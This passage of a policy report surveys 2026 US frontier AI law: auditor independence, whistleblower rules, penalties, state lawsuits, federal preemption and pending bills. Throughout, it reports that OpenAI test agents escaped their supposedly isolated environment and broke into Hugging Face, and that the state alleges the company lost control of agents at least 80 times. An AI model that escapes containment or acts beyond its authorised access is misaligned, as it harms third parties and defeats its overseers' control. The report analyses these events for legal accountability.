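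Illinois doesn't license auditors, but it requires them to have "demonstrated competence" and experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The act does not define a financial interest, which could become a problem in such a small field. METR, for example, does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations. But it has disclosed that it doesn't pay for all the computing power it uses on their products, and that this and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff.

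Accenture, a consulting firm, is a harder case. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture would provide evaluators to work inside Anthropic, but NPR reported that another part of Anthropic has a deal with Accenture to promote its tools to other firms. That deal could arguably be either a "financial interest in the other party" or just a contract. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies before. If Illinois barred all such ties, there might be no qualified auditors left to hire.

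### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, neither of which requires any developer to be audited. The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to hire an auditor as a condition of developing or running an AI system in California. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it a "landmark law" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

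| | SB 315 (Illinois) | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year | No | No |
| Who has duties | Large frontier developers | The state, and auditors that want its designation | Anyone who offers or conducts AI audits of a certain kind |
| Main date | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |

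SB 813 creates official recognition for AI auditors. By the start of 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. It must also set grounds for suspending or removing one, such as misleading the agency or lapses in cybersecurity. Designated auditors will report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and funding.

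A developer might choose such an auditor to help defend itself in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. This gives careful companies some reward for paying for a good audit, but a careless company could also try to defend itself with a narrow one, and the judge or jury would have to notice what the auditor had left out.

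AB 1405 deals with that risk more directly. It covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct these audits. In each report, the auditor must list what it did not assess and any important gaps in the evidence or access it received. Auditors may not check their own work, so a firm that designed a developer's monitoring could not then audit it. A firm also may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Auditors that the Accord's signatories hire could also fall under these rules if they examine controls that SB 53 requires.

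These independence rules are stricter than the Illinois ones. AB 1405 bars any "financial, business, employment, or other" tie that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's objectivity, which would make the Accenture arrangement much harder to defend. Illinois requires audits but has only brief rules for auditors, whereas California's detailed rules apply to audits that no developer has to undergo. To save money, a developer could hire one California-registered firm for audits in both states, and the better rules would then spread without new legislation.

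### Employees who report dangers

Employees can often spot a breach long before an auditor arrives. At OpenAI, on-call staff knew about the agents' message board in June, about a month before the public learned of the Hugging Face break-in.

SB 53 added whistleblower protections to California's Labor Code. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The second ground is more valuable because a company can create such a danger without violating SB 53. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

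Illinois copied most of this. A late draft published by the Illinois General Assembly also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who reported a problem monthly updates on what the company has done about it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter, except that a director accused in a report doesn't get to see it. The draft does not list retaliation among the violations that can be fined, and the act creates no private right to sue, so an Illinois employee fired in retaliation would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

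The main weakness is the definition of a covered employee, someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents". A safety team member who sees a colleague delete a bad test result is covered, but a programmer who sees the same thing may not be. Contractors and outside evaluators are probably not covered either, because they are not employees in the ordinary sense. General whistleblower laws protect many of these people when they report illegal conduct, but give much less protection to someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

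Protection also depends on whom an employee tells. Dan Selsam of OpenAI addressed his warning about evaluations to the public, and neither state's AI law protects public statements or conversations with journalists. This limit is reasonable because companies have real secrets and officials can keep them. But an employee who tells the attorney general and sees nothing happen has no protection for taking the concern outside the government and the company. Connecticut has also enacted whistleblower protection for AI workers, though it has no safety-framework law like those of the other three states.

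### Penalties and defences

SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same cap for a first violation and allow up to $3 million for each later one. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that only the state attorneys general enforce the three laws and that private citizens cannot sue for violations. One exception is that Illinois's emergency management agency can itself fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its ownership statement.

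The good-faith defence covers only misleading statements. The company must have made the statement in good faith, and the statement must have been reasonable in the circumstances, so the defence would not cover an honest but careless claim. Nor does it excuse a late incident report, a missing audit or a broken promise in a safety framework. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI could use the defence against a charge that it had misled the public about its compliance, since it published its reading of the framework, but not against the charge that it had released the model without the required safeguards.

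The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, or about ten and a half minutes' worth. For a developer just above the $500 million threshold, it is 0.2%, or about 17 and a half hours' worth. It is more useful to compare the fine with the gain from breaking the rules. If a new model raises the larger company's revenue by 1%, each day of earlier release brings in about $1.4 million. Skipping a promised test to launch one day sooner would then bring in enough to cover the maximum fine.

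Repeated violations would increase the total fine, but it would still be small relative to the company's revenue. If the company skipped a promised test before each of twelve releases in a year, and a court counted twelve violations, California could seek $12 million. Illinois could seek $34 million, about six hours of the company's revenue. The laws do not specify how to count violations, so a state lawyer might argue that each day, each model or each missing test is a separate violation. Several states could also fine the company for the same conduct.

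Comparing the fine with revenue leaves out consequences that could hurt a developer far more than the fine. A finding that it lied about catastrophic risk could drive away hospitals, banks and government customers. The finding could also help people who sue the company under other laws, and the state's case would make its engineers testify and hand over their messages. These consequences matter most to a company that sells to cautious customers and expects the state to sue. No case under the frontier laws is known so far, so a developer has little reason to expect one.

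### What attorneys general have done

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was already building an AI accountability programme in February 2026, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in gave several states a much stronger reason to act. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues in other states complained to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. They thought the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama announced its own subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

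California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) claimed that developers have a legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks by their models "during model testing and development" as well as after release. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing its work on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

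California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance (conduct that unreasonably endangers or interferes with the community as a whole) and of violating the Unfair Competition Law, a broad ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Bonta's office says OpenAI promised strict controls during experimental tests but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also says the company has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times. These allegations have not been proved in court.

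OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

Press accounts of the suit do not mention a claim for SB 53's penalties. The older laws fit this case better because they do not require Bonta to show that the break-in threatened 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he has asked the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Either could cost OpenAI far more than $1 million. But a judge may doubt that a test inside a company's own research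 network is a public nuisance, and the case could take years. SB 53 may still help Bonta indirectly, because it makes OpenAI publish documents containing promises that he can compare with what happened.

### Whether existing federal law is enough

California's suit supports a common argument against new AI legislation, that general law already punishes deception, crime and injury. The argument is weaker at the federal level, where several legal tools fit some cases well but none requires a developer to look for danger before anything goes wrong.

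The FTC has the broadest power, because it can act against both unfair and deceptive practices in almost any industry. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported on 30 September that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide investigation. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. As of early December, no charges were known to have followed.

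However, a company that promises little is hard to accuse of deception, which is partly why the state laws had to require safety frameworks. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It must first obtain an order against the company and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. These orders can be useful because they often require years of outside assessments, but the assessments come only after a case.

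The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Someone who tells a model to break into a bank can go to prison under it, but careless supervision of a model is not enough. For the Hugging Face break-in, prosecutors would have to show that a person at OpenAI intended the access, and by every published account the agents chose their target themselves.

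The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November 2026 to coordinate such cases. Its founding memorandum targets misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct, according to *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) by the law firm Bracewell. The task force will also write guidance on how prosecutors should judge a company's compliance measures, which may push developers to improve them. However, the memorandum cannot create new crimes, and Bracewell expects that having to notify the task force about new investigations could slow them down.

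The task force also absorbed an earlier task force that the department had set up in January to challenge state AI laws. It now coordinates both the prosecution of AI crimes and federal lawsuits against states that regulate AI developers. Its tasks include advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

That leaves lawsuits by people harmed by an AI system. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that developers already face "incredible liabilities" if their models do damage in the real world, and at least eight states are suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT did to its users. But product liability is mostly state law, and courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. A victim also has to know whose model caused the harm, and Hugging Face learned this only when OpenAI told it.

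## When federal law displaces state law

As of December 2026, no federal statute displaces the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois. Since 2025 the Trump administration has tried to get rid of state AI laws through Congress, the courts, federal regulators and the terms of federal grants. These efforts have not freed any developer from a duty in those three laws, though they may have discouraged some legislators from passing others.

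### Express, conflict and field preemption

Congress expressly preempts state law when it writes into a statute that states may not regulate something. For example, when it deregulated the airlines, it barred states from regulating air carriers' prices, routes and services. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) discusses this precedent.

Conflict preemption can apply even when a federal statute has no preemption clause. Federal law displaces a state law if nobody can obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. For example, if a state ordered developers to publish test results that a federal statute required them to keep secret, the state would lose in court.

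In field preemption, Congress regulates a subject so completely that it leaves no room for state rules, even rules that agree with the federal ones. Nuclear safety is the usual example. A state may turn down a nuclear plant for economic reasons, but it cannot set its own radiation standards for nuclear plants.

Conflict and field preemption are both weak grounds for challenging California's SB 53 today. Congress has passed no statute on frontier models, so it is hard to argue that federal law occupies the field, and a developer can publish a safety framework in California without breaking any federal law. An express preemption clause in a new federal statute would be far more effective.

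A federal preemption clause can set a floor or a ceiling for state rules. The federal minimum wage is a floor, because states may require employers to pay more. Suppose Congress gave developers seven days to report a critical safety incident. If that were a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but a developer that took the 15 days California allows would break federal law. If it were a ceiling, New York could not enforce its shorter deadline, and developers in every state would have seven days. Congress can also bar state rules without replacing them, as it largely did with airline prices.

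### Why the President needs Congress

The Constitution makes itself, federal laws made under it, and treaties supreme over state law. An executive order is not one of these. A federal agency's regulation can preempt state law, but only because Congress gave the agency the power to make it. No statute gives the President such a power over AI models.

Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), instructs federal officials. It objects to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and directs several agencies to find ways to challenge state AI laws.

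### What the December 2025 order has produced

The table gives the results that had come to light by early December 2026.

| Part of the order | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task force to sue states (Section 3) | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January; the Justice Department joined a suit against Colorado in April |
| Commerce Department's list of "onerous" state laws (Section 4) | 11 March 2026 | Deadline missed; no list has come to light |
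| Conditions on broadband money (Section 5) | 11 March 2026 | Deadline missed; no sign by June of money withheld |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a disclosure standard (Section 6) | 90 days after the Commerce list | No proceeding has come to light |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement (Section 7) | 11 March 2026 | Proposal published on 1 July; no final version has come to light |
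| Recommendation to Congress (Section 8) | None | Framework released in March; Congress has not enacted it |

Then-Attorney General Pam Bondi created the litigation task force through an internal memo. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported that the task force could challenge state laws on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations override them, or that they are illegal for other reasons.

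xAI challenged Colorado's AI law on grounds other than preemption. The law, SB 24-205, passed in 2024 and required companies that develop or use "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI's suit, filed on 9 April 2026, argued that the statute compelled speech, regulated conduct outside Colorado, was too vague and wrote racial classifications into law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026).

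The Justice Department joined on 24 April and relied entirely on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It argued that the law pushed companies to discriminate between groups to even out their statistics, and that it exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. Neither argument would easily apply to SB 53, which does not address race or sex.

Three days later, a magistrate judge paused enforcement at both sides' request, as Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reported. He did not decide whether the law was constitutional. Colorado then replaced the law with a narrower one on automated decisions that have serious consequences for people, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

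The administration probably deserves only part of the credit for that. Governor Jared Polis had told legislators he had reservations when he signed the original law, and two drafts of a replacement were already circulating within days of the department's arrival.

The federal government went to court against Colorado's AI law by joining a company's suit instead of starting its own. In June, the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) reported no indication that the White House had carried out its threat to challenge a state's AI law in court, which is true only if Colorado is left out. No federal suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 had come to light by early December. The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force has since taken over the litigation task force's staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force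 to Counter AI Misuse*.

Companies can also challenge state laws without the government's help. In July xAI sued Minnesota over its ban on "nudification" tools, which add realistic intimate body parts to pictures. The law allows penalties of $500,000 per violation. On 4 September a federal court declined to block it, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). Because the decision was based largely on delay, it is little guide to how xAI's free-speech argument would fare against another law.

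Free speech challenges are probably a bigger threat to the frontier laws than preemption. Section 4 of the order directs the Commerce Department to look for state laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and SB 53 and its two successors mostly require disclosure. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories of content such as hate speech. Courts more readily let states require companies to disclose plain facts about a product, such as a model's release date. A company's estimate of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe is partly an opinion.

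### The two regulators

The President told the FTC to explain when its ban on deceiving consumers overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The argument is a form of conflict preemption. If customers expect accurate answers and a state makes the company distort them, the company breaks federal law by obeying the state, so federal law overrides the state law.

The FTC published its proposal almost four months late. Mondaq's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy* (2026) says the proposal suggests that state laws may be preempted where they require conduct that would violate the FTC Act. But Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, saw no meaningful argument for preemption.

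Moriarty has the better case because the FTC accepts that a company can avoid liability by telling customers, truthfully and prominently, what its model aims to do. A company could therefore obey both laws by changing the model as the state requires and telling its customers. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) explained that even a final statement would not be a binding regulation. The policy statement would also not affect SB 53, because that law does not require changes to any of a model's answers.

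The FCC's assignment is much closer to what the frontier laws cover. It was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. But its 90 days begin only when the Commerce Department publishes its list of onerous state laws, which the department had not done as of March, according to Mondaq's *The Curious Case Of Executive Order 14365's Impact On AI Regulation* (2026).

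Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, opposed preemption by the FCC, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Congress set up the commission to regulate communications by wire and radio, so the commission would also have to persuade a court that Congress had given it power over AI models.

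### Money and exceptions

The order would, as far as federal law allows, deny states on the Commerce list "non-deployment" money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme, a $42.5 billion federal fund for internet connections. Non-deployment money is for purposes other than building networks. Agencies were also to consider attaching conditions to other grants. A state with an offending law could keep such a grant if it agreed not to enforce the law while receiving the money.

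Supreme Court precedent requires conditions like these to be clear and related to the purpose of the grant. This probably explains why the President told the Commerce Department to describe how fragmented AI laws threaten broadband projects. The connection is weak, because a rural town can get fast internet whether or not OpenAI publishes a safety framework.

If the threat worked, states with more broadband money at stake should have passed fewer AI laws. Brennen (2026) found in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that states that had enacted AI laws by 1 July averaged $742 million in broadband funding, while the others averaged $921 million. That difference fits the theory, but it is weak evidence because it depends on California. Brennen expected California to pass an AI law before the end of the year, which would raise the average for states with AI laws to $874 million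 and lower the average for the others to $780 million.

Other signs suggest that the order influenced legislators. By 1 July, 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws, down from 39 states and 121 laws at the same point in 2025, although ten of the states that had not acted were still in session. The Los Angeles Times reported that some Republican leaders cited the order when they blocked bills, so a threat can influence a legislature even if no court would uphold it.

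Under Section 8, the recommendation to Congress could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centres (apart from general permitting reforms), or a state government's own purchase and use of AI. Officials could add other exceptions, but frontier safety is not among those listed.

The exceptions limit only the recommendation, and Section 3 does not stop the government from suing over a child-safety law. The White House has said, however, that it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. State legislators still seem to have responded to these signals, because Brennen noticed a shift in 2026 towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection.

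The White House released its recommendation in March 2026 as a "national policy framework". It urged Congress to preempt state AI laws inconsistent with its own approach and to pass legislation protecting children, intellectual property and free speech.

### The failed moratorium

The 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, forced the vote. Supporters then tried to add the moratorium to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and which therefore attracts proposals that might fail on their own. That attempt also failed, and the President signed his order in December.

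The 99 senators who rejected the moratorium could still disagree about a federal law that replaced state rules with something comparable. The moratorium was an unusually bad proposal because it would have removed state rules without adding federal ones. SB 53, then still a bill, would have been unenforceable until about 2035. Blackburn herself released a bill in March 2026 whose full title includes the words "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos".

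Later proposals have tried to offer such an exchange. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft that combined federal duties for large developers with a three-year freeze on some state laws. They also tried to divide AI regulation between the federal government and the states.

### Building a model and using it

Their draft would have let states keep regulating how people use AI but barred them from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

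Car law works in a similar way. The Clean Air Act largely stops states from setting emission standards for new vehicles, though California can apply for a waiver. Each state, however, sets its own speed limits. The division is harder to make with AI, as four California rules show.

| Rule | Main duty | Likely result under the June draft |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data | Falls |
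| SB 942, in force since 2 August 2026 | AI providers offer a detection tool and mark generated content | Mostly survives |
| SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework | Mostly falls |
| Employment regulations, in force since 1 October 2025 | Employers may not use automated decision systems to discriminate | Survive |

AB 2013 is the easiest case. Engineers build models from training data, so a law about that data targets development on almost any reading. California could reply that the law does not restrict what data developers use and applies only once they offer the system to the public. But a rule that makes a company disclose how it built a product is more naturally read as regulating development.

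SB 942 mostly concerns the output of finished systems. A company can use separate software to add a hidden mark to an image after the model has made it, without changing the model. If the only reliable method were to train the model to mark its own images, a developer would have a better argument that the state was regulating development. Other parts of the amended law cover cameras and large online platforms, according to Mondaq's *The Big Long List Of U.S. AI Laws* (2026), and these would survive however images are marked.

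SB 53 is the most important case and the least clear. Its main duties apply to companies because they trained a certain kind of model, and the June draft contained a federal safety framework to replace the state one, so the draft was evidently meant to displace SB 53. But SB 53 also covers a developer's use of its own models. California could argue that a confidential summary about engineers using a model to write code concerns use, just as a rule for a bank using the model to write letters does.

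That argument is reasonable unless the engineers are writing code for the next model. In that case, the same activity is both use and development, and a judge would have to decide which category applies. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested during a model's development. The June draft would have made it hard for a state to pass a law on how to contain such tests, however much damage they did to another company.

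The employment regulations clearly govern how AI is used. They apply to employers that screen job applicants with AI, require them to keep records for at least four years, and can hold them liable for tools bought from someone else. The regulations may still affect how developers build models, since employers will avoid products that get them sued. A state could take advantage of this by regulating customers so strictly that developers had to change their models. A court might rely on the word "targeting" to strike down a law written for that purpose, but legislators rarely state such a purpose openly.

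The administration's own theory gives almost the opposite results. In the December order, the administration objected mainly to laws against biased outputs. Mondaq listed the statute behind California's employment regulations among those that could conflict with the FTC's position. AB 2013, which the June draft would displace first, does not require a model to change any of its outputs. Two people who support "preempting burdensome state laws" may therefore have quite different laws in mind.

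### Is there really a patchwork?

One argument for a single national rule is the cost of complying with different state laws. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). The President made the same point in his order and added that the burden falls hardest on start-ups. Neither gave a figure for compliance costs, and good measurements for the three frontier laws are hard to find. All three are new, and two have not yet taken effect.

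The burden of complying with separate state laws depends heavily on a company's size. Suppose, hypothetically, that each law required two full-time employees at $400,000 a year each, and that none of the work for one state could be reused for another. Fifty such laws would cost $40 million a year, which is 8% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold and 0.08% for one with $50 billion. Three laws would cost the smaller company $2.4 million a year, or about 0.5% of revenue.

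Even that is probably too high for the frontier laws, because New York and Illinois copied much of California's. A developer can publish one safety framework for all three states if it is detailed enough for New York. The extra work comes from the differences, such as separate filings, the 72-hour deadline New York and Illinois set for reporting incidents, and the Illinois audit. Start-ups avoid most of this work because the main duties begin at $500 million in revenue.

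The complaint is fairer for AI law as a whole, because a small company that sells hiring software or chatbots may have to follow different rules in many states. An industry association reported in December 2026 that state AI regulation had expanded that year (Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). But most of those laws do not address catastrophic risk, so their number is a poor reason for removing the three that do.

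President Trump made a different argument when he signed the order. He said that if companies had to get 50 approvals from 50 states, "you could forget it", because one hostile state would be enough to stop them. This is a good argument against state licensing of AI models. None of the three frontier laws requires approval, although a future law might.

Supporters of a national rule also point out that frontier models released online are available across state borders. A developer will usually follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, so California can in effect make policy for Texans, who can't vote in California. The Supreme Court weakened the constitutional form of this argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians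 eat. The concern about democracy is still valid, and Congress could act on it.

National security is the federal government's strongest argument for displacing state law. The NSA can measure a model's hacking ability against classified knowledge that no state official may see, and only the federal government can negotiate with China. If fifty state offices held confidential reports on unreleased models, foreign spies would also have more targets. These reasons support federal control of tests for dangerous capabilities, but they are much weaker grounds for stopping California from requiring a company to publish a safety plan with national security details removed.

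The states' best reply is that Congress has not acted. Without state laws, the main protection against a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would be the companies' own promises and whatever pressure the President chose to apply. States can also test a rule before it applies to the whole country. If the Illinois audits prove worthless, other states can choose not to require them.

Some evidence already suggests that Congress learns from the states. The June draft used SB 53's thresholds for catastrophic risk and required independent audits while Illinois's audit bill was awaiting the governor's signature.

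State experiments are less useful if nobody ever uses the results to settle on a rule, and more experiments are likely now that Democrats hold 30 governorships, having won six more in November 2026. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, warned in May that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because the state laws differ. Delay also gives each state time to build an office and a budget around its law, and to gain voters who would notice if the law were displaced.

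Trahan has since moved towards the states' position. In November she was reworking the bill so that it would preempt only less stringent state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill would then set a minimum standard that states could exceed. California could keep experimenting with stricter rules, and developers would lose most of the uniformity they had hoped to get from a federal law.

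## The bills in Congress and their chances

The most detailed federal proposal on frontier AI is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House in July 2026. It would require large developers to hire outside auditors and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model. Neither it nor any rival bill had become law by early December. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but they will need some Republican votes to get past a Senate filibuster and many more to override a veto.

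### From one draft to many bills

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte has a master's degree in AI and founded a video game company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

The draft also dealt with cybersecurity, worker training and school curricula, so as many as eight House committees could have claimed a say in it. The sponsors therefore split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that eleven bills had cleared the House Science Committee but none had reached the House floor. On 25 June the committee approved a bill that would write CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*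 (2026). The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the office, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times the office's 2026 budget.

The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, one of its Democratic sponsors, wanted the committee to vote on it that month and to add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, but neither was known to have taken place by early December.

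Trahan published a summary of a rewritten version on 19 November. Lau and colleagues reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Their split does not delay her much, because she would have had to reintroduce the bill in January anyway.

The table compares these proposals with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in autumn 2025. The entries for the FRONTIER Act come from the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and the others come from official summaries and press reports.

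| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Trahan's revision (November) | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test | Large developers, under their own frameworks | Large developers, under their own frameworks, which must meet federal minimums | No change announced | The Energy Department; developers above 10^26 FLOP must take part |
| Internal use covered? | Yes | Yes | Yes, with new duties on AI that builds AI | Apparently not; the tests precede market release |
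| Audits | Every six months, by licensed auditors | Every year; the largest developers also need a licensed verifier | More than in July | The government evaluates models itself |
| Incident reports | Yes | Within 72 hours | More than in July | None reported |
| Power to stop a model | None reported | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | No change announced | Yes, if the developer doesn't take part |
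| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying a suspension | No change announced | At least $1 million a day |
| Effect on state law | Bars laws on model development for three years | Bars new duties in three areas, with no end date | Bars only weaker laws | None reported |
| Status | Never introduced as one bill | In committee; expires in January 2027 | Summary only; no full text by 29 November | Introduced; expires in January 2027 |

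Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, also released an outline of a SAFE AI Act in November. An outline commits its sponsors to much less than a bill does. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks, according to a brief mention in a single article, The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

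### Private verifiers with a federal licence

The FRONTIER Act places more requirements on larger developers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. A developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers also need a safety framework and an annual audit. Very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also hire a licensed verifier.

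These thresholds would cover a well-funded laboratory much sooner than the state laws do. The imaginary laboratory that had raised $5 billion but sold almost nothing would count as large once its three-year revenue passed $50 million, provided it had spent $1 billion on development. In California, it would need revenue of more than $500 million in a single year. However, the official who administers the act could only raise the thresholds, so Congress would have to amend the law if small distilled models turned out to be dangerous.

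As in Illinois, the annual auditor checks whether the company has followed its own plan. The licensed verifier has the harder job of judging whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. The bill's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk.

That standard is sensible in principle but hard to apply. Suppose a model will probably bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 10%, the expected harm is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet measure such a probability accurately enough to tell 1% from 10%, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The definition also doesn't account for who gets the benefits and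 who bears the risk.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. An applicant would have to submit its testing methods and show that its staff were qualified and that it was independent of the AI industry. Once hired, the verifier could see unredacted records and examine the company's systems. At least every six months, it would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company would then have 14 days to explain what it would do about any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether it thought that was enough.

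But the bill doesn't expressly require the company to make the corrections the verifier recommends. The penalties in this part are for violations such as denying access, missing a report or lying in one. A company that received a damning report and honestly replied that it planned to do very little would have met its duties under this part. The Under Secretary could narrow this gap by writing strict minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which companies would have to follow.

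The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the idea of licensed verifiers, favors the bill. But Fathom (2026) asked for the government to have the power to make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

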